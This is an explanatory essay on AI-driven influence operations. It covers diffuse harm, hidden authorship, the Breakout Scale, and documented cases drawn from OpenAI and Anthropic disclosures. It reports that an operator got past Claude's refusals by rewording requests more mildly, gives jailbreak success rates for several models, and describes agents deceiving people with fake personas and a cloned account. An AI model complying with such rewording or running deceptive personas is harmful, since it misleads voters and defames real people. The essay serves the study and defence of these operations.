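# AI-driven misinformation campaigns: diffuse harm, hidden origins, and methods of detection and attribution

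## What makes these campaigns a diffuse harm with no clear author

An AI-driven misinformation campaign is an organised effort to mislead the public in which software writes the articles and messages, produces the pictures or runs the accounts that spread them. Such campaigns are hard to deal with because they usually do a small amount of harm to each of a great many people, and those responsible work to stay unknown.

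Suppose a story appears online claiming that a dairy company sold milk from infected cows and that government inspectors knew. Two weeks before an election, a voter reads it in a neighbourhood chat group, where a friend has forwarded it from someone else. The company learns of the story when supermarkets ring about falling sales, and its staff find it on a news site under the name of a reporter nobody in the trade has met. The agriculture ministry receives four hundred angry letters, no two worded alike. The voter knows which friend forwarded the story, the company knows which website published it, and the ministry has the names on the letters, but none of them knows who made the story up or whether it was written by a person or a language model (software that generates text in reply to instructions).

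### The terms

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation spread in order to deceive. Whoever invented the milk story spread disinformation, while the friend who forwarded the same words in good faith spread only misinformation. The difference is intent, which outsiders can seldom check. *Beyond Disinformation* (Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues, 2026) concludes that intent usually can't be proved directly, and proposes inferring it from several signs together: careless or selective use of evidence, accounts that do not behave like real people, coordination among those accounts, and a lack of disclosure.

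An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion or decisions while hiding who is behind it. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines such operations by their covert or deceptive character, whether or not the message is true. A hundred accounts posing as pensioners and quoting a genuine inflation figure would count as one, but someone publishing false claims under his own name would not.

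The operator is the person or organisation that runs a campaign day to day, and the sponsor is whoever orders or pays for it. They may be the same. *Online Influence Campaigns* (Musulan, Xia and colleagues, 2025) lists government bodies, political parties, hired companies, activist groups and people seeking money among those behind such campaigns. It cites a count of about $60 million in contracts for hired companies between 2009 and 2020, which is probably too low. Some operators need no sponsor. During the 2016 US election, entrepreneurs in the town of Veles, in what is now North Macedonia, built a business out of Facebook groups and cheap websites about American politics, as Jacob Wallis recounts in *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (2022), a Carnegie Endowment collection edited by Smith, Bateman and Jackson.

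### Small shares of a large loss

Diffuse harm is harm spread over so many victims that each share is small or hard to prove, although the total may be large. Suppose two million customers believe the milk story, throw out their milk and buy a more expensive substitute, losing $5 each. Together they lose $10 million. A person who lost L dollars and has a probability p of winning in court gains from suing only if p × L exceeds the cost of the case. If L is $5, even a certain win would not cover a $50 filing fee.

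Victims can pool their claims. If they could recover $10 million together, a single investigation and lawsuit costing $1 million would be worth the money once the chance of success passed one in ten. But they would still need to identify a defendant. If the operator has hidden well enough to reduce the chance of success to one in a hundred, the expected recovery is $100,000, far less than the case would cost. Hidden authorship therefore removes much of the reason for victims to act together, when their individual losses are already too small to justify acting alone.

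The harm is also hard to prove. If the dairy's monthly sales swing by 3% either way with prices and weather, a 1% loss caused by the story will not stand out. In *Beyond the individual* (2021), an article on harm from AI in general, Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, named both obstacles. The "threshold problem" arises when a loss is too small to justify the cost of challenging it, and the "knowledge gap problem" arises when the victim does not notice the loss, or cannot demonstrate it and tie it to a cause.

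Smuha also distinguishes three kinds of harm. Individual harm is a wrongful setback to the interests of an identifiable person, such as a dairy worker who loses a job over the story. Collective harm is the sum of such setbacks across a group, so the $10 million counts as collective harm. Societal harm goes beyond that sum and damages an interest held by society at large. In the milk case, that interest might be the public's ability to believe true food warnings. Even someone who drinks no milk and never saw the story is worse off if people ignore the next genuine warning.

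A sceptic could reply that this is only indirect individual harm, since each person who falls ill will be a victim. Smuha answers that the interests differ, because even a person who never goes to court has an interest in honest courts. The dispute matters less for these campaigns than it first appears to. Either way, the later losses are delayed, build up from many separate acts and involve many intermediaries, all of which Smuha regards as typical of societal harm. She compares such harm with pollution, where a single discharge may be fairly harmless but the accumulation is not. She acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because people can see and measure an oil spill.

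Writers on influence operations raise lost trust more often than any other societal harm. Goldstein and colleagues treat it as a separate harm because a campaign that changes nobody's mind can still, once exposed, make people doubt honest sources. They cite survey experiments in which people who had learned about deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people in video or sound) became more likely to mistake real videos for fakes. A politician can exploit that doubt by dismissing genuine footage as fabricated, an advantage that the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the "liar's dividend".

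There is a good argument that AI erodes trust, but measurements of how much trust has declined, and how much of the decline is due to AI, are poor. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 86 publications on generative AI's harm to the information environment. A little over a fifth of them cited declining trust as a concern. Only nine claimed to measure any impact, all through surveys or one-off experiments. To attribute a decline to AI, researchers would need to know how much people trusted beforehand and why, and then rule out every other influence.

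### Four questions in one

Attribution can mean finding out whether a machine made the content, which model made it, who ran the campaign or who paid for it. Answering one of these questions seldom settles the next.

In October 2019 the US state of Idaho invited public comments on a change to Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A Harvard Medical School student submitted comments written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as though they came from ordinary citizens. Goldstein and colleagues recount that volunteers in a follow-up survey could not tell them from human comments. Even an official who recognised the comments as machine-written might well have suspected a lobby group rather than a student running a study. Identifying the model would not have helped much either, because GPT-2 was an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so OpenAI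 could not see who used it.

When a model runs on its developer's own computers, the developer can see which accounts use it. Social media companies will struggle to match text to a model without the developer's help, but even the developer may not be able to identify the people behind an account. In 2024, OpenAI found that a Russian operation was using its tools, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet. OpenAI called it "Bad Grammar" but could not identify the group behind it.

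An identified operator may also be working for somebody else. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) cites a case that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in April 2025, in which a service ran fake social media personas to promote political narratives for its clients. Exposing such a service does not identify its clients. Restrictions on who may use a model have the same weakness, because clients can work through a marketing firm that has many legitimate reasons to hold an account.

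Who ran a campaign and whether a machine wrote its text are separate questions, so answering the first doesn't answer the second. For example, investigators tied many fake accounts to the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian organisation that posed as American activists online, when people still wrote the posts.

### The Breakout Scale

Investigators also need to judge how much a campaign matters before they know who is behind it. The usual tool is the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, a long-standing investigator of influence operations, set out in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale* (2020). It is based on how many platforms carry the content and how many communities see it, both of which anyone can observe while an operation is still running. A community is a self-defined group with a common source of news, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. The examples below come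 from Nimmo's later essay in the collection by Smith and colleagues.

| Category | How far the content has travelled | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform, one community | Twitter bots that repeat a message and retweet only one another |
| Two | Several platforms without leaving the original community, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forgeries on more than 300 platforms and forums, mostly to silence |
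| Three | Several platforms, and several communities on each | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation, once influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Britain and Venezuela picked it up in late 2020 |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat it uncritically | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from IRA accounts |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians amplify it | The musician Roger Waters repeating a false claim about Syria's White Helmets rescue group |
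| Six | It causes, or credibly threatens, action in politics, diplomacy or the street | Pakistan's government summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event staged by the Indian Chronicles operation |

An operation moves from Category One to Two when it reaches a second platform or a second community, and to Three when it reaches both. Operators can open accounts on more platforms themselves, but finding new communities depends on other people's interest, which is why Secondary Infektion could post nearly everywhere and stay at Two. From Category Four upwards, an outsider, such as an editor, a pop star or a minister, takes the decisive step. Nimmo places celebrities above the press because a candidate for office draws coverage from many outlets at once, and a musician reaches people who don't follow the news.

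Operations can skip categories. Secondary Infektion jumped from Category Two to Category Five when Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, unveiled trade documents the operation had planted online before a general election. Nimmo therefore advises rating a long campaign moment by moment, as its impact rises and falls. He also warns that investigators can cause a breakout themselves. He suggests telling the platforms about a Category Three operation before telling the public, since a news story might push it to Category Four.

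The scale rates an operation's potential for impact, not the damage done, so a story that costs two million like-minded people $5 each is in Category One if it stays inside one community on one platform. The scale also suits operations that seek a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit* argues that it underrates those that work through private conversation or by becoming part of a community, and Anthropic made a similar point about the service it exposed. For example, the four hundred letters to the ministry could change a decision without first spreading in public.

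### From troll farms to the first company reports

Covert persuasion is much older than the internet. In the 1980s the Soviet Union spread the claim that the US government had created HIV in a laboratory, and a 2005 study found that 27% of African Americans still believed it. Social media made it cheaper to reach people, but the Russian effort around the 2016 US election still needed hundreds of staff, and staff leave traces. Goldstein and colleagues mention misused idioms, repeated grammatical errors, and a backtick where a native speaker would type an apostrophe. Investigators often found campaigns because tired writers had copied and pasted the same text.

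Soon after OpenAI unveiled GPT-3, a much stronger language model, in 2020, there were forecasts that machines would take over the writing in disinformation campaigns. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, tested the model on six tasks common in such campaigns. CSET reported in *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021) that GPT-3 excelled at producing varied short messages on a set theme with little human help, and did reasonably well at rewriting news articles to a new slant. For the persuasion task, people selected from the messages GPT-3 wrote. After survey respondents read five of these short messages, the share opposed to sanctions on China doubled. They answered straight after reading, so the survey did not show whether the change lasted.

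Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quoted CSET's judgment that no system of the day could replace the whole IRA. CSET thought managers might come to instruct a machine and pick the best of its output, where they had once supervised teams of writers. Because the text was hard to distinguish from human writing, CSET advised defenders to focus more on the fake accounts that spread it than on its authorship. In May 2021, CSET called automated campaigns plausible but not inevitable. In a second study that December, it called a future of AI-powered campaigns "likely inevitable" and expected firms that sell influence as a service to adopt the tools.

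Goldstein and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, drew on a workshop of 30 specialists to produce the fullest of the early forecasts. They expected cheaper text to bring in more operators and favour hired firms. Campaigns would grow, and chatbots might argue with targets one at a time. Messages would read better in languages the operator spoke badly. They would also be harder to detect, because a model can word every post differently and so avoid the repeated text that used to expose campaigns. Goldstein and colleagues called their forecasts speculative, and judging their accuracy requires later measurements of reach and persuasion.

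OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, published on 30 May 2024, provided the first evidence from inside an AI company. The company had closed accounts linked to five operations, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel, which had used its models mainly for social media posts and comments. None rated above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024), and OpenAI saw no significant growth in their audiences from its services. But in a passage quoted by SiliconANGLE (2024), the company conceded that it does not always know where the text goes after it leaves its systems.

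## How AI produces a campaign's content and fake people

To spread the milk story, somebody has to decide what it should claim, write it in many versions, invent people to tell it and post it at suitable times. Influence operations did all of this by hand for decades, but now use AI for much of the writing and some of the other tasks. The most detailed account of how people and AI divide this work is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on nine influence operations that used Claude, the company's language model. Anthropic could watch operators prepare their material, which a social media company cannot do, but it could not follow the material once they had posted it. It also chose its most notable cases, so the nine are not a representative sample of campaigns.

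### From talking points to posts

People still decide what a campaign is for. An operator in Kenya decided to praise the energy minister for stopping an electricity price rise, then gave Claude the topic, talking points and hashtags. AI helps at this stage mainly by processing raw material. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, gave Claude local news, polling data and the opposition's social media posts and got back articles in Russian, which saved the work of a reporter and a translator.

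AI saves campaigns the most work in writing and rewriting. At the height of the IRA's effort around the 2016 US election, a team of 400 people produced almost 1,000 pieces of content a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Other campaigns saved work by writing one message by hand and pasting it everywhere. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* calls this "CopyPasta" and explains that it appeals to campaigns because people tend to rate a claim as truer after seeing it several times. A language model can repeat the claim without the identical wording that used to expose such campaigns. The Kenyan operator ordered posts in batches of exactly 50, told Claude to make them look like spontaneous comments from the public, and used the same template to advertise shops.

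Models also translate. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites in some 20 languages, and Iranian state-aligned operators worked in six. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a paper about the risks in Africa, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) point out that models perform unevenly in African languages, and that grammatical text may miss the politics and history that would make it persuasive. They expect campaigns there to keep relying on local people, but they don't think this offers much protection, because the shortage of data that limits the models also weakens automatic moderation and fact-checking in those languages.

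A campaign also needs people who appear to be saying all this. *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, from Georgetown's McCourt School, notes that generative AI can write for a particular community much more convincingly than the people behind older fake accounts did. In Anthropic's cases, operators used AI-generated profile photos, wrote biographies for nonexistent reporters and invented political spokespeople. People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, animated AI-made figures styled as average Iranians and gave them Persian voices.

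Because a model can't invent a reputation, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues worry about hybrid campaigns. In these, influencers, journalists or apparently ordinary citizens pick out machine-written drafts, edit them and post them under their own names to readers who already know and trust them.

Operators automated scheduled posting long ago without AI, and language models now help them write the software for it. The most valuable outlets still belong to people. In the Central African Republic, for example, a Russian-speaking operator aired material every day through a radio station that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had created in 2017.

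That operator also used Claude to manage its staff. Claude drafted employment contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, devised a system for grading the staff's articles, and recommended which employees to keep and which to dismiss. In 2021, CSET had predicted nearly the reverse, with managers supervising machines instead of writers.

### One person in Bangladesh

Anthropic traced a fake-news operation to a single person in Gaibandha District, Bangladesh, who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and avoid detection. Each time it ran, a custom program prompted Claude to write 15 headlines, three detailed false stories in Bengali and 15 picture descriptions. The output totaled at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 picture descriptions, equivalent to about a hundred runs. Claude could not make images, so the operator probably gave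 the descriptions to other AI models. The operator then converted the output to audio and video, and a second program scheduled the videos on YouTube at least a month ahead.

The stories promoted the Awami League, which has been out of power since an uprising in 2024, and accused its opponents of being foreign agents. The operator used livestreams on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok to target rural supporters with limited literacy, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". Anthropic rated the operation Category Three on the Breakout Scale because it found matching videos on several channels across the three platforms. It found no evidence of an audience beyond those channels, and no proof that the party directed or paid for the work.

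The operator chose the side, the audience and the emotional tone, and built the system. Once it was running, it needed very little attention, whereas a newsroom producing the same volume would have had to pay writers every day.

### A platform for sale in Malaysia

The Malaysian case was commercial. Anthropic linked a Claude account to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that it said sold access to an election-manipulation platform. The operator advertised a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem" in its documents.

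Claude helped to build most of the system. One part combined census and electoral data with millions of voter records to find divisions over race, religion and royalty in each of Malaysia's 222 parliamentary constituencies. Another ran about 1,000 fake accounts on X, formerly Twitter, which behaved like ordinary users for a while before being used in the campaign. A control panel let the user set how many artificial views a target should receive, and one request was for a million views on the sitting prime minister's account. Anthropic did not name a client, and the request does not show that the prime minister knew about it.

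The platform also had its own news site, Malaysia Pulse. Software collected genuine Malaysian reporting, used the model to rewrite it several times and published it under invented bylines. The site carried articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets too, with the attribution removed so that they passed for independent local journalism.

The operator produced dossiers containing false allegations against an opposition politician and civil-society organisations. Claude researched the people named and found nothing to support allegations against them. It refused some requests and identified one dossier as material for political defamation, but the operator reworded the requests in milder terms and continued the work.

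Anthropic rated the operation Category Two because it was present on several platforms but showed no sign of reaching real communities. The operator's own control panel recorded figures in the millions for one senior official's account, but Anthropic could not check them, and a firm selling influence has an incentive to show large numbers.

BBS denied any "involvement, knowledge, or approval" and said it was checking whether someone previously associated with it had used its name, according to Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026). The MCMC, Malaysia's communications regulator, is handling the investigation there. According to Anthropic, the operator had sought a contract with the MCMC, apparently without getting one. On 23 November 2026 a deputy minister told parliament that the MCMC had made no further progress because it was still waiting for Anthropic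 to reply, as Morden reported in *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response* (2026).

### From single prompts to stored instructions

A language model without added memory starts each conversation with no information from earlier ones. In the simplest kind of misuse, an operator types a request (a "prompt"), copies the answer, and explains everything again the next day. Anthropic reports that operators increasingly keep their standing instructions in files and reuse them across sessions.

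One such file guided an operation that Anthropic linked with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. It gave Claude a persona called "Deadshot" and, across hundreds of sessions, the same mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, worldwide. The operator managed about 300 fake influencer accounts as part of this work. Such instructions can also reveal who wrote them, and this file named senior UAE officials as the intended recipients.

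The people linked to the MEK shared an AI agent, software in which a model carries out a task over many steps and uses other programs to do so. Each workspace had its own long-term memory files, which listed banned words, approved sources and rules for managing accounts. One member loaded the group's founding doctrine for the others to reuse. The agent could then produce content without a person directing each session. People still checked the results. Correctors passed drafts up to managers, and a committee gave approval.

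Central files also let people produce content without coordinating or even knowing one another, and they reduce the skill newcomers need. One operator was building a course to teach the method. But when a file recurs almost word for word in hundreds of sessions, an AI company can search for the repeated text.

### DCWeekly before and after AI

These cases show how operators use AI but not how much they gain from it, because nobody could observe the same campaign without AI. DCWeekly, a Russian influence operation's site that posed as an American news outlet, came close to providing that comparison because its operators began using AI partway through its run. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, collected a nearly complete record of the site's posts before the operation became public and analysed the 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023.

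They dated the change to 20 September. Until then, every story was a near-verbatim copy from a few other sites, mostly the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, with the original site's name replaced by DCWeekly's. From that day the wording was new, although the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories published elsewhere. One article from the first day carried a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Other leaked notes showed that a model was also scoring possible source stories for importance, presumably to help choose which to use.

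Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Production had slumped in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues mainly used the busier period before the slump for comparison, to avoid overstating the increase. They could not rule out other changes in the operation at the same time, such as hiring staff.

To measure the range of topics, they had a statistical model divide each article among 28 topics and calculated the entropy of the result:

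H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article entirely about football scores zero, and one that mixes several topics scores higher. The average rose from 0.29 before the switch to 0.45 after it. Wack and colleagues interpreted this as the site covering more subjects, but the average measures how much each article mixes topics. A site that published half its articles purely on football and half purely on crime would still score zero.

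The change in sources is better evidence that DCWeekly's range widened. When it copied articles, it was limited to outlets that already had the slant it wanted. With AI, it could take a story from Fox News or translate one from Russian state media, and add the slant while rewriting. Its subjects also changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and the score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Both increases remained after Wack and colleagues accounted for coverage of Ukraine and of Israel, which Hamas attacked on 7 October.

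They then tested whether quality had suffered. They drew ten articles about the war in Ukraine at random from each period and ran a survey experiment with 880 American adults. Reading the articles substantially raised agreement with their main claims in both periods. The older articles raised it slightly more, but the difference could be due to chance. Ratings of the website's credibility differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could also easily be due to chance.

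The experiment found no sign that the site's articles became less convincing as their volume grew, at least on this one subject and with a model that is now several generations old. Still, the 2.4-fold increase consisted mostly of slanted copies of real news. Those copies probably made the site look genuine when it carried the invented stories that mattered to the operation, such as the claim that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated that story on social media.

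### Which models would comply

An operator also needs a model that will do the work. In April 2026 the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research and training body in Riga, published *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), a comparison of eight models. Testers used prompts designed to make each model break its rules. For misinformation, the prompts succeeded 5.75% of the time with Anthropic's Claude-4-Sonnet, 17% with OpenAI's GPT-5 and 71.25% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The highest rate was 80%, for an open-weight model whose safety training had been deliberately removed.

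Newer models have replaced the ones tested, so the ranking doesn't show what operators can use now. The percentages also measured only compliance, not whether the text would have persuaded anyone. A low score is only partly reassuring, because many campaign tasks, such as translating an article or rewording a post, are ordinary work for a language model and don't resemble an attack. The nine operations Anthropic reported all got useful work out of Claude. The figure for the altered open-weight model will probably stay relevant longer than the others, because its developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

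*Beyond Spam Bots* also describes a seven-day campaign against a heart medicine, in which software picked an anxious online community, created five personas and adjusted its messages as results came in. The paper gives precise outcomes, including more than 85,000 people reached, but doesn't make clear whether the campaign was simulated or run on real users, so the campaign can't count as a documented case of an autonomous operation.

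### The argument about AI swarms

Some researchers expect software of that kind to become a new type of threat. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, an article in *Science*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that

- keep persistent identities and memory;
- coordinate towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content;
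- adapt in real time to engagement, to signals from the platform and to people's responses;
- operate with minimal human oversight;
- can work across platforms.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that AI swarms would not have the limits of older campaigns. On Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the content from Russia's Internet Research Agency, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Human staff are expensive and slow, and can test only a few variations of a message. A swarm could join many communities at once and make a view look widely held in all of them, and people adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues present these harms as conditional, depending for instance on whether platforms keep rewarding engagement over authenticity.

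How much AI adds to these campaigns depends largely on whether labour was what limited the older ones. If the IRA's difficulty was that few people outside a small group paid attention, producing more posts with less labour would not have solved it. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues could reply that a swarm would win attention differently, by talking with people over months instead of broadcasting to them. The documented cases show only some of the capabilities a swarm would need to do this.

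| Capability the argument assumes | Closest documented case | What the case lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of personas that coordinate fluidly in real time | About 1,000 accounts on the Malaysian platform | A user set the targets from a control panel |
| Mapping social networks and entering communities with tailored appeals | People linked to the MEK profiled individuals in Iran from over 500 channels | People chose the purpose and approved the output |
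| Imitating humans well enough to escape detection | The same group's agent cloned a real activist's account and chatted with his contacts | Little; as far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not notice |
| Improving itself through constant experiments | None; the Malaysian control panel counted likes and views | No sign that the software changed its own tactics in response |
| A permanent presence that slowly shifts a community | The UAE-linked persona, reused over hundreds of sessions | No evidence of a lasting effect on any community |

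Schroeder returned to the question in October 2026 with the group that wrote the paper on Africa, which found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues proposed a four-level scale. At the first level, people use models to write, translate or vary messages, as at DCWeekly. At the second, people direct many accounts with distinct identities, as with the Malaysian platform. At the third, agents respond to engagement and change their messages or targets with less supervision. At the fourth, agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals.

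The Bangladeshi operation is hard to assign to one of these levels. It ran with less supervision than most of the others but repeated a fixed routine without adjusting to its audience, so it was highly automated but did not resemble a swarm. The MEK-linked agent was closer to the third level because it had a memory and could hold a conversation, but a committee oversaw it. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect such mixed teams of people and AI to remain the more immediate concern, because people still supply the strategy, access to accounts and local knowledge.

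## How the people behind a campaign stay hidden

The people who plan and fund a campaign could be identified through their names, employers or bank accounts, so they put other people and organisations between themselves and the audience. Suppose a rival dairy is behind the milk story. It could pay a public relations firm, which could found a "Food Safety Institute", which could hire a graduate to write about infected herds. If a local newspaper then reported the graduate's findings, voters would see a news story about research, with no mention of the rival dairy.

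Investigators use the term laundering for passing a claim through apparently independent people or outlets so that its source disappears. Each intermediary removes a different piece of evidence and leaves traces of its own. Adding intermediaries also makes the source harder to reach. An investigator who starts from the newspaper story has to get past four of them (the newspaper, the graduate, the institute and the firm). If the investigator had an independent 70% chance of getting past each one, the chance of reaching the rival dairy would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%. In practice, a single document can expose several intermediaries at once. Much of what OpenAI knows about the furthest-reaching operation it has disrupted came from the operators' own paperwork.

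### Hired firms

A sponsor can hide its role in a campaign by paying a firm to run the accounts and websites. The sponsor's name then appears only on a contract or invoice that outsiders never see.

Hiring a firm can also hide the motive. Investigators often start by asking who benefits from a message, but a firm with many clients may publish messages that benefit opposing sides. LKM Company, the French advertising agency that Anthropic identified as being behind about 70 fake news sites, changed its political position according to who was paying. It published at least 8,913 articles, mainly for readers in the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different audiences. Anthropic saw signs that at least one customer had a stake in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda, but it could not confirm who the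 customers were. It found no evidence that a government had directed the work.

Firms leave traces because reusing resources saves money. LKM registered its web addresses over ten weeks in mid-2025 and hosted the sites together, which let Anthropic connect them to a single operator.

### The institute with borrowed experts

A front organisation makes a message appear to come from a respectable source. Readers judge a claim partly by what its source stands to gain, and an institute with a neutral name and a list of professors seems to have little to gain.

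The International Burke Institute presents itself as an "expert community" in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) connected it to ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. The institute claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. One, on migration, came from the Migration Policy Institute but appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. The institute also published its own "sovereignty index", which was favourable to Russia, and the copied research probably made the index look more serious.

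ChatGPT played a small part in the campaign. The operators used it mostly for social media posts promoting the website, and told it to hide any sign that they were Russian. The site's articles did not come from OpenAI's models, and one contained a clue to its origin, a reference to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans named that coalition after a traffic light, *svetofor* in Russian, so the phrase was probably a bad machine translation of a Slavic original.

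A front organisation also has to make claims about itself that other people can check. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the institute's list of experts included at least three current or former Council experts who had not heard of it. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, denied being a partner. The institute names no founder or leader, and it disputed press coverage of the affair in an unsigned statement. Meta, which removed related activity from Facebook and Instagram, found that the operators had also tried to put fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic websites.

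OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale. Most of its posts got few views, though its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. A few real people in Israel seem to have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but OpenAI could not determine their relationship to the operators in Russia. They may have been accomplices, or the operators may have deceived them too.

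Some operators impersonate an existing organisation instead of inventing one. Anthropic found influence operations impersonating real institutions, including a human rights organisation. This gives the impostor a ready-made reputation, but the real organisation may notice and disown it. Anthropic also found that Claude had helped ghost-write testimony delivered at a live session of the UN Human Rights Council, where the diplomats listening would not have known who wrote it.

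### Seven authors who did not exist

When a campaign publishes under an invented author's name, editors, courts and journalists have no real author to question. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, which exposed two campaigns. OpenAI named the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines" after the seven journalists its operators had invented.

The operators used ChatGPT to improve long English articles, mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to draft emails offering them to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the seven names. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the articles appeared in roughly a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, but one had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook.

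OpenAI did not identify the outlets, but NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) named two, which had vetted the authors very differently. NBC News counted at least 21 articles by four of the authors in the Middle East Monitor, which is based in Britain. At Daily Kos, a progressive American site, one of the authors had posted in a community section that anyone can join and that staff do not review before publication. The total of almost 100 articles therefore includes some that no editor chose, as well as republished copies.

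The same operators generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two. The same people, using the same AI tool, thus spread their material much further through editors than through fake accounts. OpenAI has found that, among the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years, those that got material into real media tended to spread further.

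AI also removed the unnatural wording that used to give such authors away. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that ChatGPT had helped the Iranians produce language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought a similar operation would have struggled much more with this a few years earlier.

An invented author still has no past for others to find. In April 2026 the general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group, received an interview request from a "Michael Chen" at a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* reports that searches found nobody of that name connected with the publication, that the email came from a generic "reporter" address, and that Chen offered only written questions. Model Republic also reported links between the site and Targeted Victory, a political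 consulting firm, and alleged that a political fund tied to OpenAI appeared to be paying for the site, though the funding is much harder to establish than the reporter's absence.

OpenAI thought Bogus Bylines looked like the work of a commercial firm for hire. The accounts seemed to originate in Iran, and their users wrote mainly in Persian and connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. OpenAI could not identify the firm, so it could not name a client either.

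Operators can also use fake personas to influence what a real person says. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers and clerks. They wanted to encourage a former Chinese police officer living there to talk about the failures of American policy. If the officer had done so, the audience would have heard a real person's sincere opinions without seeing the fake accounts behind them.

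### Staff who did not know their employer

Unlike invented staff, real staff can interview people and turn up at meetings, but they may later reveal who hired them. An operator can reduce that risk by never telling them who they work for.

The second campaign in OpenAI's October report was a Russian operation in Latin America that hid behind a front called the Social Research Center. The operation aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region and partly to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. The center described itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region. A person using the name "Mia Clark" hired researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work, as Lautman recounts in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (2026). OpenAI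 called the operation "Dark Clark" after that name.

The centre published more than 60 articles. Much of this appeared to be original research by the employees, and OpenAI concluded that they acted in good faith and did not know they were working for Russians. Software that looks for machine-written text would have found little in such work. A functioning research centre gave its owners a reason to approach experts and a reputable name they could use later, even if articles about the Indian diaspora did not obviously help Russia.

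Unwitting staff leave more evidence than invented ones, including appointment letters, salary records and messages with instructions on what to research. But this evidence would lead an investigator first to Mia Clark, and the employees could not say who was behind her.

The operators themselves left the fullest record, because they used ChatGPT mainly to write reports on their work for an unknown superior. These reports included work done without AI. The operators also used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of these circulated online, and Antoniuk reports that fact-checkers and officials publicly rebutted some of the false claims. But AI-made fakes were a minority of the workload, according to NPR. Linvill described the operators as underlings looking for a shortcut, which helped get them caught.

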